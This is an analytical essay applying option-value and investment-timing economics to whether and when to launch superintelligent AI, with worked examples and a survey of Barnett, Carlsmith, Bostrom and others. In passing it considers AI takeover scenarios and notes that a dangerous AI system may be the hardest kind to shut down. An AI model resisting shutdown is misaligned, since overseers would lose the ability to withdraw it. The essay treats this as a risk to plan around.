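In the investment examples, the good payoff could rise from 150 to 1,500 while the bad one stayed the same. If the current risk p0 is fixed, the possible later estimates of risk cannot vary independently in this way, because the average of p1 must equal p0. Any chance that research will lower the estimate must be balanced by a chance that it will raise it. Someone who is sure that next year's research can only lower her estimate should already have a lower estimate today.

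Suppose the current risk is 10 per cent, and there is a 90 per cent chance that research will lower it to 5 per cent. The average must stay at 10 per cent, so there is a 10 per cent chance that the research will raise the risk to 55 per cent. With a threshold of 40 per cent, the gain from waiting is a tenth of the difference between 0.55 and 0.40, or 0.015. If the good result would instead lower the risk to 1 per cent, the bad result must raise it to 91 per cent, and the gain is 0.051. The society gains more by waiting for research that could be more reassuring, but only because the same research could also be more alarming.

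This makes the principle less one-sided than it appears. Anyone who hopes research will show that a launch is safe must, to be consistent, also expect that it might show the opposite.

### When the risk is already above the threshold

If p0 is above p*, launching now is worse than the fallback, and the society should hold off even if it expects to learn nothing more. Bernanke made the same exception for investments with a negative present value, which the investor should always defer.

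News then matters to a different choice, which is whether to give up the launch for good or keep it possible. More bad news would not change anything, because the society is already holding off. Only good news can give the option to launch later any value:

value of keeping the option = E[ max{p* − p1, 0} ]

Any cost of keeping the launch possible must be subtracted from this amount. Maoz's good news principle for exit follows the same logic, because permanently renouncing the launch is like leaving a business forever.

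Suppose the current risk is 50 per cent and the fallback is again worth 0.6. A perfect test would show half the launches to be safe, and each of these is worth 0.4 more than the fallback, so the option is worth 0.2. The test with 70 per cent detection and 15 per cent false alarms, which was worthless at a current risk of 10 per cent, is now worth 0.08. If the launch passes, the risk falls to 26 per cent and the society can go ahead. If the alarm goes off, the risk rises to 82 per cent and the society takes the fallback, as it would have done without the test.

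News is most valuable when the current risk is at the threshold, because the options are then equally good. With a fallback of 0.6, a perfect test is worth 0.06 at a current risk of 10 per cent, 0.24 at the threshold of 40 per cent and 0.2 at 50 per cent.

Häggström's criticism of safety tests therefore supports opposite conclusions depending on whether one judges the current risk to be above or below the threshold. He judges it to be well into double digits and far more than he would accept, so he holds that developers must show that the risk is small before they deploy, and that they should not deploy if their tests cannot show this. But someone who considers the current risk acceptable could agree with all of his criticism and conclude that waiting for the test results is pointless.

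### What the fallback is worth

Whether a launch is above or below the threshold depends on both q and p0. Häggström discusses a version of the threshold that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls a person's "Faust parameter", the highest probability of extinction she would accept for the sake of continued AI development. Aaronson put his own at 2 per cent, which corresponds to a fallback worth 0.98. He argued that humanity faces many other dangers even without advanced AI, and that the hope of AI averting them is worth that risk.

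With Aaronson's threshold, the estimates of Bengio and Amodei would rule out a launch today without further news. With a fallback of 0.6, the same estimates are below the threshold, and only bad news could justify waiting. So two people may agree on how dangerous AI is but disagree on whether stopping requires evidence of danger or proceeding requires evidence of safety.

Häggström warns against applying such a threshold to each new AI model separately. The threshold has to cover the whole transition, because if every release carries a 2 per cent risk of extinction, humanity is more likely than not to be extinct after 35 releases.

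The table shows how the value of the three tests changes with the fallback if the current risk is 10 per cent. Each gain is relative to the better choice without news.

| Fallback value | Threshold risk | Better choice without news | Perfect test | 80% detection, 10% false alarms | 70% detection, 15% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80% | Launch | 0.020 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 40% | Launch | 0.060 | 0.012 | 0 |
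| 0.8 | 20% | Launch | 0.080 | 0.046 | 0.029 |
| 0.95 | 5% | Fallback | 0.045 | 0.022 | 0.010 |

The fallback is worth little if refusing to launch means losing most of what the future could offer. Carlsmith supports restraint on AI development but thinks that deciding never to build superintelligence would be a serious mistake. He also doubts that this option is available, because restraint will be too imperfect to last. If so, the fallback may be a later launch by somebody less careful, which could lower q further.

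The fallback is worth nearly as much as success if a safer launch remains possible later. Suppose the society could launch in a few years at a risk of 3 per cent, and waiting would reduce the value of the outcome by 0.02. The fallback is then worth 0.95 and the threshold is 5 per cent, so launching today at a risk of 10 per cent would be a mistake. The reason to wait in this case is safety progress, which Bernanke's model leaves out, rather than news.

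The fallback's relative value, q, also depends on how bad the catastrophe would be. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026), Matthew Barnett argues that AI systems that destroyed humanity would probably build their own civilisation. He considers this a disaster for everyone alive, but not the loss of all future value that an asteroid might cause. Suppose such a world is worth 0.3 on a scale where the fallback is worth 0.6 and success is worth 1. The fallback is then three-sevenths of the way from catastrophe to success, so q is 0.43 and the threshold rises from 40 to 57 per cent.

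David Denkenberger replied in a comment that the two futures are very unlikely to be almost exactly equal in value, and that even a tiny difference matters enormously over such vast futures. Barnett answered that preventing a takeover today may only postpone the loss of human control, in which case the difference lasts only briefly by astronomical standards. Denkenberger thought this argument would require the eventual loss of control to be practically certain.

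### The dispute over option value

People who want to slow AI down often appeal to option value. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* gives the general argument that one should not yet take an irreversible action that will still be possible later, even if it would be worth taking were this the only chance. The essay presents this argument as important but in need of qualification.

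Barnett disputed the argument in February 2024 in a running thread on the EA Forum, *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes* (2020). He objected that the same reasoning would have favoured delaying the Industrial Revolution, along with all sorts of moral and social changes. The commenter emre kaplan replied that the change AI brings will very likely be irreversible and that people can still learn about AI by studying it, so extra time to think and plan would make humanity less likely to get stuck with a poor outcome. In kaplan's view, a 2 per cent increase in the chance of reaching "utopia" instead of "mediocrity" is far more important than reaching utopia ten years earlier.

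Barnett answered that every action is in some sense irreversible and that large changes are only less reversible than small ones. He took kaplan's argument to be a general case for delaying large changes, which he thought history did not support. Another commenter, Michael_PJ, replied that people in the eighteenth century could not have used the information that a delay would have brought. If they could have, it might have been right to wait. He added that the good outcome is easy to see in hindsight and does not prove that caution would have been wrong at the time.

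Bernanke's condition supports part of each position. Barnett is right that irreversibility and importance are not enough to justify waiting, because waiting for news gains nothing unless some possible news would stop the launch. But the same condition makes the Industrial Revolution a poor comparison, since it is hard to think of anything Britain could have learned by waiting a few years in 1760 that would have persuaded it to give up steam power. Kaplan's case is stronger to the extent that AI research can produce news that would stop a launch. However, time to think and plan could also make the launch safer, and Kaplan's 2 per cent does not separate that benefit from the value of news.

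In his 2026 essay, Barnett added that he could find no historical case in which a general principle of caution before momentous changes was clearly vindicated. He also pointed out that caution on the scale of a whole society usually requires coercion, and he prefers a presumption of liberty. The coercion is a real harm and should be counted in c. The lack of precedents is weaker evidence, because waiting usually looks wasteful afterwards even if it was right. With the test that is worth 0.012, 83 out of 100 societies that wait get an all-clear and launch late, nine abandon a launch that would have succeeded, and only eight avoid a catastrophe.

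Barnett would accept one year's delay to reduce the probability of extinction by ten percentage points, but not ten years' delay to reduce it by one point. These two judgements imply that the loss from a year's delay is between 0.001 and 0.1 of the loss from extinction. He also estimates that nearly a billion people who might otherwise have been saved would die during a decade of delay, which suggests a figure of about 0.012 a year. If Kaplan's comparison means accepting ten years' delay for a reduction of two percentage points, his figure must be below 0.002. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how harmful delay would be, although Barnett also thinks that extinction is very unlikely and that delay would do little to prevent it.

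Some opponents of delay think the useful information will come from using the technology, not from waiting. Barnett argues that aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer through widespread use, and Gans (2024) finds that learning about harms through use generally favours faster adoption of AI, especially if adoption is reversible.

Carlsmith thinks an ideally coordinated world would probably delay superintelligence by at least a few years, mainly because the first years of extra safety research would reduce the risk so much. But he objects when advocates treat restraint as worthwhile even at a risk of 1 per cent or less, or want to continue it until there is something like a formal proof of safety. If the only reason to wait is news, the upper bound supports him. At a risk of 1 per cent, even perfect information is worth less than 0.01. If a year's delay loses 0.0075 in value, such information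 cannot justify waiting more than 16 months. Demanding a proof of safety means setting the threshold near zero, which makes sense only if the fallback is worth almost as much as success.

Carlsmith is more confident about "building the brakes", which means ensuring that society could restrain AI development if stronger evidence of danger appeared. Bernanke's investor can always decline to build, but a society that receives bad news may be unable to stop. If it has only an even chance of acting on an alarm, the value of the test falls from 0.012 to 0.006, which is less than the 0.0075 lost by delaying a year. Brakes would make any bad news more useful, including news that arrives before the launch without a delay.

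In the debate about human extinction, one argument for keeping civilisation going is that people can learn whether its future is good and end it later if it is not. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* replies that the inhabitants of a terrible future would probably lack the ability or the motivation to do so. *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* argues that stopping AI development will become more difficult as the technology becomes more valuable, because once AI reaches human level, the financial temptation to continue will be intense and industry lobbyists will resist a pause. If so, a society that waits for clear evidence of danger may be unable to respond when the evidence arrives.

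In 2026, 1,095 employees of leading AI companies, about 4 per cent of the workforce, signed an open letter calling for the ability to control the pace of development. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) distinguished preparing the option to slow down from slowing down now. Until the AI company Hugging Face was hacked, he would have said that a forced slowdown was premature and the available tools were poor, but he would have supported shifting resources into safety. *Radical Optionality* similarly recommends that governments avoid overregulation in the short term while building up the information, authority and competence to regulate if the need becomes clear.

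Opponents of regulation also use option value. *The Value of Waiting*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, points out that regulators can act now or hold their authority in reserve until they know more. On this view, the law is the commitment worth postponing.

The argument for waiting works for a law that would be hard to repeal, as long as legislators can still pass it later. Temporary restrictions sometimes become permanent. Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear power was supposed to last three months but became part of a complete phase-out. But if a catastrophic launch happens while legislators wait, they lose the option to pass the law. They can wait only while the news they need is likely to arrive before the launch.

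## When waiting changes the risk or the stakes

Bernanke assumed that an investor who waits a year can still build the same project, and that she knows in advance how much the delay will cost her. These assumptions suit a steel plant better than a dangerous technology, because people who delay a launch can use the time to make it safer, and they remain exposed to other dangers while they wait.

### Safety progress

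Suppose the risk of a launch is 10 per cent today, and a year of safety engineering is certain to reduce it to 8 per cent. Launching now is worth 0.90, and launching in a year is worth 0.92 before subtracting the loss from waiting. The delay therefore gains 0.02, even though nobody expects any news. If a year's delay loses 0.0075, the figure based on Carlsmith's death rate, the society should wait.

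Mensink and Requate (2005), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, split the investment theorists' option value into the value of new information and a value of postponement that has nothing to do with uncertainty. Traeger points out that the postponement value can be negative. It is always negative in Bernanke's model, because next year's launch is the same as today's minus the cost of waiting, so only news can make waiting worthwhile. With the safety work, the postponement value is 0.02 − 0.0075 = 0.0125, so the society should wait even if no possible news could change its mind.

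Bernanke excluded this case by assuming that the cost of building never falls. If that cost falls, the cost of waiting becomes negative. The gain from waiting cannot be negative, so his condition then implies that the investor should wait regardless of what she expects to learn.

How long the society should go on waiting depends on what else might happen in the meantime. Let s₀ be the chance that a launch today would succeed and s₁ the chance that a launch next year would. Let h be the background hazard, the chance that some other disaster destroys everything during the year. If all that matters is whether the transition eventually succeeds, the society should wait if:

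(1 − h) × s₁ > s₀

With s₀ = 0.90 and s₁ = 0.92, this holds as long as h is below about 2.2 per cent. In continuous time, the society should wait while the percentage growth rate of the chance of success exceeds the background hazard rate, and launch when the two rates are equal.

If the launch risk shrinks at a constant proportional rate g, the society should launch once the risk has fallen to h/(g + h). The table applies this formula to a launch risk of 10 per cent today and a background hazard of 1 per cent a year.

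| Rate of safety progress (g) | Risk after one year's work | Risk at which to launch | Best delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5% | 16.7% | None |
| 10% | 9.0% | 9.1% | 1.0 years |
| 25% | 7.8% | 3.8% | 3.8 years |
| 100% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 2.3 years |
| 300% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 1.1 years |

Intermediate rates of progress justify the longest delays. When progress is slow, no delay is justified, because the background hazard grows faster than the launch improves. When progress is fast, most of the possible improvement comes early, so a shorter delay is enough. Bostrom also found this pattern in his 2026 paper, according to Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development*.

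Even a safety programme that made the launch completely safe would justify only a limited delay. If the chance of success today is 90 per cent and the hazard is 1 per cent a year, the limit is ten and a half years. With a hazard of 0.1 per cent a year, it is about 105 years.

The formula leaves out any lasting fallback. If the hazard never fades, a civilisation that never launches will eventually be destroyed, so it should launch at some point, however dangerous the launch remains. A civilisation with a secure alternative worth 0.6 need not take that risk.

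The formula's answer also depends on which losses the decision-maker cares about. A government that fears for its own survival might put h at 5 per cent instead of 1 per cent. If g is 25 per cent, it would launch once the risk fell to 16.7 per cent, while humanity as a whole should wait until the risk fell to 3.8 per cent. A new safety technique that cut the risk from 20 to 10 per cent could therefore prompt this government to launch too early.

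### Good news that justifies delay

So far we have assumed that the society knows how fast safety will improve. In practice it would learn this over time, and some of what it learned would be encouraging.

Suppose the current risk is again 10 per cent, the fallback is worth 0.6 and each year of waiting reduces value by 0.01. Next year, the society will receive one of four pieces of news. The table compares what a launch today would then be worth with the best choice available if the society had waited. The difference is the size of the mistake it would have made by launching today.

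| News next year | Probability | Value of having launched today | Best choice after waiting | Mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The risk is only 2% | 25% | 0.98 | Launch, 0.98 | 0 |
| The risk is 60% | 4% | 0.40 | Fallback, 0.60 | 0.20 |
| The risk is 10%, but a method with a 2% risk is a year away | 30% | 0.90 | Wait again, 0.97 | 0.07 |
| The risk is 10%, and no better method is coming | 41% | 0.90 | Launch, 0.90 | 0 |

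Multiplying each mistake by its probability and adding the results gives a gain from waiting of 0.029, well above the 0.01 lost by waiting. The alarming news in the second row contributes only 0.008 of this gain. Without the third row's safer method, the society should launch at once.

The news in the third row is good in the ordinary sense, since it raises the society's prospects from 0.90 to 0.97. But people would regret having launched the year before. They would regret it more the better the new method was, so the size of the good news matters here.

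The first row also has good news, but about a fixed risk, so the news cancels out as in Bernanke's proof. The safer method, by contrast, helps only those who have not launched yet.

The rule that Bernanke stated in terms of mistakes survives, but the investor must now count more things as mistakes. Let Lₜ be the payoff from launching at date t, and let Qₜ₊₁ be the value, next period, of not launching yet, which includes the fallback. Launching today is then a mistake of:

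M = max{ Eₜ₊₁[Lₜ₊₁], Qₜ₊₁ } − Eₜ₊₁[Lₜ]

She should wait if the average of M is greater than c. In Bernanke's model Lₜ₊₁ and Lₜ are the same, so M is zero whenever she would launch next period. If payoffs depend on the launch date, M can be positive even when she would launch next period, because that launch may be safer than today's. It can also be negative if delay has made the launch worse.

The common summary, that only bad news matters, is wrong here unless "bad news" means any news that would make one regret launching. In that sense, the safer method is bad news for anyone who has already launched, just as the collapse of the cartel in Bernanke's energy example is good for the country but bad news for owners of energy-saving machines. But with this definition, it no longer follows that only evidence of danger can justify delay.

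Buyers of ordinary technology face a milder form of this problem. Someone who buys a phone may be annoyed to learn the next day that a much better model is coming out in a month. Smith and Ulu (2022), in *Technology Adoption with Uncertain Future Costs and Quality*, note that possible future improvements can make waiting the best choice even when a simple net present value calculation favours adopting now.

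*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) uses a model of companies adopting AI to show when an improvement favours waiting and when it does not. A firm can deploy an AI system today or wait a year to see how far the technology has advanced. If it deploys today, it captures only a fraction of the later advance, because upgrading may mean changing suppliers or redesigning workflows. Faster expected progress can therefore make AI more valuable to the firm and immediate deployment relatively less attractive. Tewari, who works at a venture capital firm, calls this an "AI waiting paradox".

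In the simplest case, the firm learns nothing from using the system early. Faster expected progress then favours waiting if the chance that the firm will want to adopt next year is greater than the fraction of later improvements that an early adopter would capture. If that chance is 80 per cent, faster progress is a reason to wait when today's system would capture 30 per cent of later improvements, but a reason to deploy now when it would capture 90 per cent.

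In Bernanke's model, an investor who invests now is certain to benefit fully from any later good news. Waiting can't raise that chance above 100 per cent, so the prospect of good news never gives her a reason to wait. A society that launches a dangerous technology now may still benefit from much of the later good news about what the technology can do, such as its curing more diseases than expected. But it gains almost nothing from later progress in launching safely, because by then the launch has either succeeded or ended in catastrophe, and a safer method is no use in either case.

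### News that safety is hard

If safety progress is a reason to wait, evidence that safety is very hard can count both for and against waiting. It raises the estimated risk of launching now, but it may also show that further work will achieve little.

The second effect can be stronger. In the earlier example, the society should not launch today at a risk of 10 per cent, because it could launch in a few years at a risk of 3 per cent and lose only 0.02 by the delay. Research might then show that the problem is much harder than anyone thought, so that the risk today is really 16 per cent and a few years' work would reduce it only to 15. The later launch would then be worth 1 − 0.15 − 0.02 = 0.83, and the threshold would rise from 5 to 17 per cent. Launching today would be worth 0.84, so the society should launch at once unless it has a better alternative, even though the risk is higher than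 the 10 per cent it previously rejected.

If the news is worse still, the society should neither launch nor wait. Suppose a launch carries a risk of 50 per cent today and 49 per cent in a few years, and never launching is worth 0.6. The society should then give up the launch, because waiting would hardly reduce the risk. But if the risk would fall to 10 per cent over the same few years, the later launch is worth 0.88 and the society should wait for it.

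A high risk alone therefore does not show that a temporary delay is worthwhile. Kokotajlo argues that society needs time to solve the problems of superintelligence. This argument requires both that the problems are serious and that time will help solve them. Someone who believes they are serious and close to insoluble has an argument for never launching. If she also believes a permanent ban is impossible or nearly worthless, she has no argument for any delay.

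A society that spends a year on safety research also learns how much progress a year of research brings. In the table of four kinds of news, the last two rows differ only in the prospects for reducing the risk. The current risk is the same in both, so even a test that measured it perfectly could not distinguish them.

### When waiting puts everything at stake

A background hazard causes a larger expected loss when there is more to gain, just as the chance of losing the opportunity did in the investment example. Bernanke's cost of waiting, by contrast, is fixed.

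Take the safety test with 80 per cent detection, which adds 0.012 to a launch worth 0.9. If the only cost of waiting a year for the results is the hazard, the society should wait if:

(1 − h) × 0.912 > 0.9

This requires h to be below about 1.3 per cent. At a hazard of 0.1 per cent a year, the same test would justify waiting up to 13 years.

Suppose a perfect test is available and a successful transition is worth G instead of 1, while the fallback is still worth 0.6 and catastrophe nothing. By the bad news principle, the test adds 0.06 to expected value whatever G is. But waiting for it reduces expected value by h × (0.9G + 0.06), which rises with G. If G is 1, the society should wait for the test as long as the hazard h is below 6.25 per cent. If G is 10, the limit falls to 0.66 per cent, and if G is 100, to 0.07 per cent.

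A very good outcome therefore counts against waiting for news. It does not count in the same way against waiting for safety progress, because a safer launch also becomes more valuable as G rises. If a year's work reduces the risk from 10 to 8 per cent, the society gains 0.02 × G and loses h × 0.92 × G. G cancels, so waiting is worthwhile only if the hazard is below about 2.2 per cent, however good success would be. When the stakes are enormous, the fixed gain from replacing failures with a modest fallback becomes unimportant, and the choice depends on which date gives the better chance of success.

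A danger counts towards h only to the extent that a successful launch would remove it. If launching would do nothing to prevent asteroid impacts, an impact next year would be equally disastrous whether or not society had launched. The risk of an impact therefore lowers the values of launching and waiting by the same proportion and does not affect the choice between them. So an advocate of an early launch must show both that the present world is dangerous and that the technology would make it less so.

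### Deaths and lost growth

Even if no disaster occurs during the wait, people die whom the technology might have saved, and everyone goes without the wealth it might have created. How these losses compare with the loss from a catastrophe depends on which people count.

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, calculated what humanity loses by settling the universe later instead of sooner. He assumed that the local supercluster of galaxies holds about 10¹³ stars, and that an advanced civilisation could use each star's energy to simulate 10²⁵ human minds. Every century of delay would then prevent about 10³⁸ human lives, or 10²⁹ a second. His more cautious estimate, which allows only for biological humans, ten billion of them around each star, is still more than ten trillion lives a second.

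Bostrom concluded that anyone who wants to maximise total well-being should put reducing existential risk ahead of speed, even though these numbers seem to strongly favour speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few years loses a tiny fraction of the possible well-being, whereas extinction loses all of it. He estimated that reducing the risk of an existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

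On the scale used here, that makes the loss from waiting no more than about one billionth a year. The imperfect safety test, which gains 0.012, would then be worth waiting twelve million years for. The loss from the background hazard, however, does not shrink as the stakes grow. At 1 per cent a year, it is about ten million times the loss from the lives forgone through delay itself. For someone with Bostrom's total view, almost the only serious objection to waiting is that something else might go wrong first.

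The conclusion depends on not discounting the future much. Bostrom thought it could still hold with some discounting. But for a planner who values each year's well-being 1 per cent less than the previous year's, postponing the whole future by a year loses about 1 per cent of its value, as much as a 1 per cent hazard would.

Bostrom reached a different result for "person-affecting" views, on which human extinction is bad only because of what it does to people who exist anyway. If none of them will live to benefit from settling space, each would lose an average of perhaps 40 years of life to extinction. He considered that a large disaster, but on roughly the same scale as poverty, hunger and disease. If there is some chance that they will live long enough to benefit, they have far more to lose from extinction, but also from delay, because they may die of old age before the technology arrives.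 Someone with this view must therefore weigh speed against safety.

The estimate of 0.0075 a year follows this second approach and is several million times larger than the estimate from the first. Under both approaches, it is worth waiting one year to reduce the risk from 10 to 8 per cent. The results differ for the trade that Barnett rejects, which is waiting ten years to reduce the risk by one percentage point. If only people now alive count, that delay loses 0.075 and gains 0.01. If all future lives count equally, the loss is negligible unless the background hazard is significant.

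The loss of life from waiting can also depend on the news. A delay loses lives only if the launch would have succeeded, since a catastrophic launch would have saved nobody. A society that gets bad news has therefore lost nothing by waiting for it. With a risk of 10 per cent, this lowers the expected loss from a year's delay from 0.0075 to about 0.0068, and a risk of 50 per cent halves it.

### Bad events with unknown dates

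In the models so far, the society does not know how risky the launch is. It might instead know that something bad will happen but not when. In *Real Options with Unknown-Date Events*, Gutiérrez and Ruiz-Aliseda found that more uncertainty about the date can make an investor commit earlier.

They studied a firm that can pay a fixed, unrecoverable cost to launch a product. Profits grow until some unknown date and then decline, perhaps because a competitor has launched something better. If the decline begins before the firm has entered the market, the firm stays out, but if it begins just after, the firm loses money.

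In a simplified example, the firm must spend 100 to bring out a product. The product earns 20 in the first year, 22 in the second, 24 in the third and so on, until a rival arrives at the end of some year. After that, the product earns nothing. The interest rate is zero. At the start of each year, the firm can enter or wait. If it waits, it misses that year's profit, but if the rival arrives at the end of the year, the firm has saved 100 by staying out. It should therefore wait as long as 100 times the chance that the rival arrives this year is greater than this year's profit.

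First suppose the rival has a one in four chance of arriving in any year, so the average wait for it is four years. The saving is always worth 25. The firm should wait through the first three years, when the profits are 20, 22 and 24, and enter at the start of the fourth, when the profit reaches 26.

The date could also be more uncertain with the same average. Suppose there are two equally likely cases. In the first, the rival is certain to arrive at the end of the first year. In the second, it has a one in seven chance of arriving each year and takes seven years on average. The overall chance of an arrival in the first year is 57 per cent, so the firm should wait. But if the year passes without a rival, the firm knows it is in the second case. The saving from another year's wait is then worth only about 14, less than the profit of 22, so the firm should enter. The greater uncertainty has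 brought its entry forward by two years.

Gutiérrez and Ruiz-Aliseda proved a general version of this for firms that would otherwise wait before entering. Spreading out the possible dates of the decline, while keeping their average the same, hastens entry if and only if it lowers the hazard rate at the planned entry date. The hazard rate is the chance that the decline begins at that moment, given that it has not yet begun. In their numerical example, the average date is two years away, and the firm enters earlier when the variance rises from 5 to 40.

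Greater uncertainty affects the hazard rate in two ways. It changes the chance that the event happens just after entry, and it changes how much the firm has learned from the event not having happened yet. In the simplified example, the chance at the outset that a rival will arrive at the end of the second year falls from about 19 to 6 per cent. The chance that the firm gets through the first year without a rival also falls, from 75 to 43 per cent. This second change would by itself raise the hazard rate, but the first effect is larger, so the rate falls.

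The standard argument that uncertainty delays investment combines two claims, that only bad news matters and that more uncertainty makes bad news more likely. Gutiérrez and Ruiz-Aliseda accept the first but reject the second. In their model, the firm still waits only to avoid bad news, but it can choose when to enter, and a wider spread of possible dates for the decline may leave less danger at that moment. They also found that, contrary to the usual result, greater uncertainty can reduce the value of the opportunity, because the decline may become more likely to come soon after the firm has paid to enter.

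A similar case for a transition would be a hidden flaw in the technology that researchers will eventually discover, though nobody knows when. Suppose researchers usually find such flaws either in the first months of study or only after decades. If they find nothing in the first year, most of the reason to keep waiting is gone, even though the flaw may still be there. But if experts were confident that such flaws take about two years to find, a first year without a discovery would be a reason to wait another year.

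## When commitment is partial, slow, one of several, or contested

Bernanke's investor makes one final choice about one project, and nobody can take the project from her while she waits. Many real commitments don't meet these conditions. A firm may be able to sell a factory at a loss, or abandon it half built. It may have two designs to choose from, or a rival that could build first. Each of these changes how much the firm gains by waiting, and some also change which news it should wait for.

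### Commitments with a way back

Abel, Dixit and colleagues (1995), in *Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment*, studied a firm that can partly reverse its investment. In the first period, the firm buys machines at a price b. In the second, it learns how profitable they are and can sell some at a resale price bL or buy more at a price bH. Usually bL is below b and bH is above it.

Let y be what one more machine earns at once, and x what it would earn in the second period. With an interest rate of zero, the firm should buy that machine now if:

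y + E[ min{ max{x, bL}, bH } ] > b

The formula puts a floor and a ceiling on x. A machine is worth at least bL to its owner, who can sell it at that price, and at most bH, because a firm without one could buy it at that price. A firm that buys now acquires the right to sell later (a put option) and uses up the right to buy later (a call option).

The table applies the formula to the earlier project, which costs 100, pays 20 immediately and, a year later, pays either 150 or 60. Each entry is the advantage of investing now over the best alternative.

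| Terms | Later payoff 150 or 60 | 1,500 or 60 | 150 or 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No resale, can buy later for 100 | 0 | 0 | −25 |
| Resale for 80, can buy later for 120 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Resale for 80, cannot buy later | 35 | 710 | 35 |
| No resale, cannot buy later | 25 | 700 | 0 |

The top row is Bernanke's case, in which only the bad payoff matters. When the investor can both sell for 80 and buy for 120, the probabilities of very good and very bad payoffs still matter, but their exact sizes do not. She sells whether the machine turns out to be worth 60 or 10, and she would have bought one later whether it was worth 150 or 1,500. Abel and colleagues call this a "Goldilocks principle" because only news that is neither too hot nor too cold affects the decision. If the bad payoff were 90, for example, she would keep the machine, and the advantage of investing now would rise from 20 to 25.

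If an investor can resell but can never buy later, the result is the reverse of Bernanke's, a "good-news principle". An investor who can neither resell nor buy later (the bottom row) faces a now-or-never choice and gains nothing by waiting, so irreversibility alone is no reason to wait. Abel and colleagues stress that uncertainty becomes a reason to wait because of the chance to invest later. Greater uncertainty also makes the right to resell more valuable, which is a reason to invest now, so its overall effect can be to encourage or discourage immediate investment.

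A society has less reason to wait if it could partly undo a launch. In the example where research has a one in ten chance of raising the risk from 10 to 91 per cent and otherwise lowers it to 1 per cent, the gain from waiting was 0.051 with a fallback worth 0.6. If a society that had already launched could respond to the bad news by withdrawing the technology, and this left it with 0.4, it would be only 0.2 worse off than if it had waited. The gain from waiting would then fall to 0.02. If the opportunity also shrinks, so that a launch after good news is worth 0.05 less than a launch today, the delay loses 0.045 on average. This is more than the gain of 0.02, so the society should launch now.

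However, the withdrawal has to work in the bad case. A machine's resale price falls when bad news reaches everyone, and a shutdown procedure may likewise fail when it is most needed, because a dangerous AI system may be the hardest kind to shut down. If withdrawal succeeds only half the time and otherwise leaves the risk at 91 per cent, the gain from waiting rises again, to about 0.036. The news must also arrive before the catastrophe, while the technology can still be withdrawn.

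### Projects that take years

Bernanke's investor can build as soon as she hears good news. If building takes six years and she waits for that news, she misses six years of good business. Bar-Ilan and Strange (1996), in *Investment Lags*, found that greater uncertainty can make a firm invest sooner when a project takes years to complete and the firm can abandon it.

Suppose a plant takes a year to build. The investor pays 30 to start and 70 to finish. Just before the second payment is due, she learns what the plant will be worth and can abandon the project. If she waits for this news before starting, she still pays 100 in total, but the plant opens a year late and loses a fifth of its value. In every row of the table, good and bad news are equally likely and the plant is worth 105 on average.

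| Plant's value after good or bad news | Start now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 105 or 105 | 5 | 0 |
| 130 or 80 | 5 | 2 |
| 140 or 70 | 5 | 6 |
| 150 or 60 | 10 | 10 |
| 200 or 10 | 35 | 30 |

A little uncertainty favours waiting, for Bernanke's reason. Once the spread is wide enough, an investor who started early abandons the plant after bad news, so she never loses more than 30. After good news, only she gets the plant's full value, so the size of the good news matters again. If the 150 in the fourth row were 1,500, starting now would be worth 685 and waiting 550.

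This result depends on the right to abandon. If she had to finish whatever she started, starting now would be worth 5 in every row, and she would do better to wait in the last three.

Maoz (2008), in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, simplified Bar-Ilan and Strange's model so that he could solve it exactly. Uncertainty always discourages investment if the construction lag is short, but the relationship is an upside-down U if the lag is long enough. The working-paper version, *Lags, Convexity and the Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, specifies that the U describes the profit at which the firm is willing to invest. As uncertainty grows, the firm first demands a higher profit before starting and then a lower one, just as waiting in the table becomes better than starting and then worse again. The longer the lag, the wider the range in which more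 uncertainty speeds up investment.

This reversal can also occur without abandonment. Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello (2000), in *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice*, modelled an electric utility that must meet growing but unpredictable demand. Its plants last forever, and it suffers a penalty for every unit of demand it cannot meet. When plants take one year to build, uncertainty makes the utility build later and bigger. When they take eight years, uncertainty affects its plans much less, and with plausible figures the utility builds slightly sooner and smaller.

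A long lag does not guarantee the reversal, though. In one version of the model in *Explicit investment rules with time-to-build and uncertainty* (2014), greater uncertainty always delays investment, and by the same amount however long construction takes.

The length of construction may be uncertain. Jeon and Nishihara, in *Certainty Equivalent and Uncertainty Premium of Time-to-Build*, cite a proof by Jeon that this uncertainty always brings investment forward. The reason is probably discounting. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, 100 received in five years is worth 62 today. An even chance of receiving it in one year or in nine is worth 67, because receiving it four years earlier raises its present value by more than receiving it four years later lowers it.

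For a technological transition, these models separate the decision to start from the decision to launch. A society could build the infrastructure for a dangerous technology now and decide whether to launch it when the news arrives. Majd and Pindyck, in *Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions*, studied projects of this kind, in which a firm spends in stages and can adjust its spending as it learns more. The case for starting early depends on the society still being able to stop. If half-finished projects create a lobby for finishing them, starting early is closer to a full commitment, and the case for waiting applies again. A staged start may also produce information, which is a separate reason to begin.

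The same logic supports starting slow safety work early. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that research will show that a launch needs a protective method that takes five years to develop. If each year of delay loses 0.0075, a society that starts only after the bad news loses a further 0.0375 over the five years. Starting today has a one in ten chance of avoiding that loss, so it is worthwhile if the early work itself loses less than about 0.004. Here too, the society would be starting a project it will probably abandon.

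### A choice between two projects

An investor choosing between two projects may need to wait, even if she would build either one immediately were it her only option. Suppose a gas plant costs 100 and is worth twice the price of electricity, while a nuclear plant costs 400 and is worth five times the price. The price is 100 today, so both plants have a net present value of 100. Next year the price will be either 120 or 80, with equal probability.

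If only the gas plant were available, she would gain nothing by waiting, because she would build it at either price. She would also gain nothing by waiting if only the nuclear plant were available, because it would break even at the lower price. But if she can choose between them, she should build the nuclear plant at the higher price, for a profit of 200, and the gas plant at the lower one, for a profit of 60. Waiting is worth 130 on average, 30 more than building either plant today.

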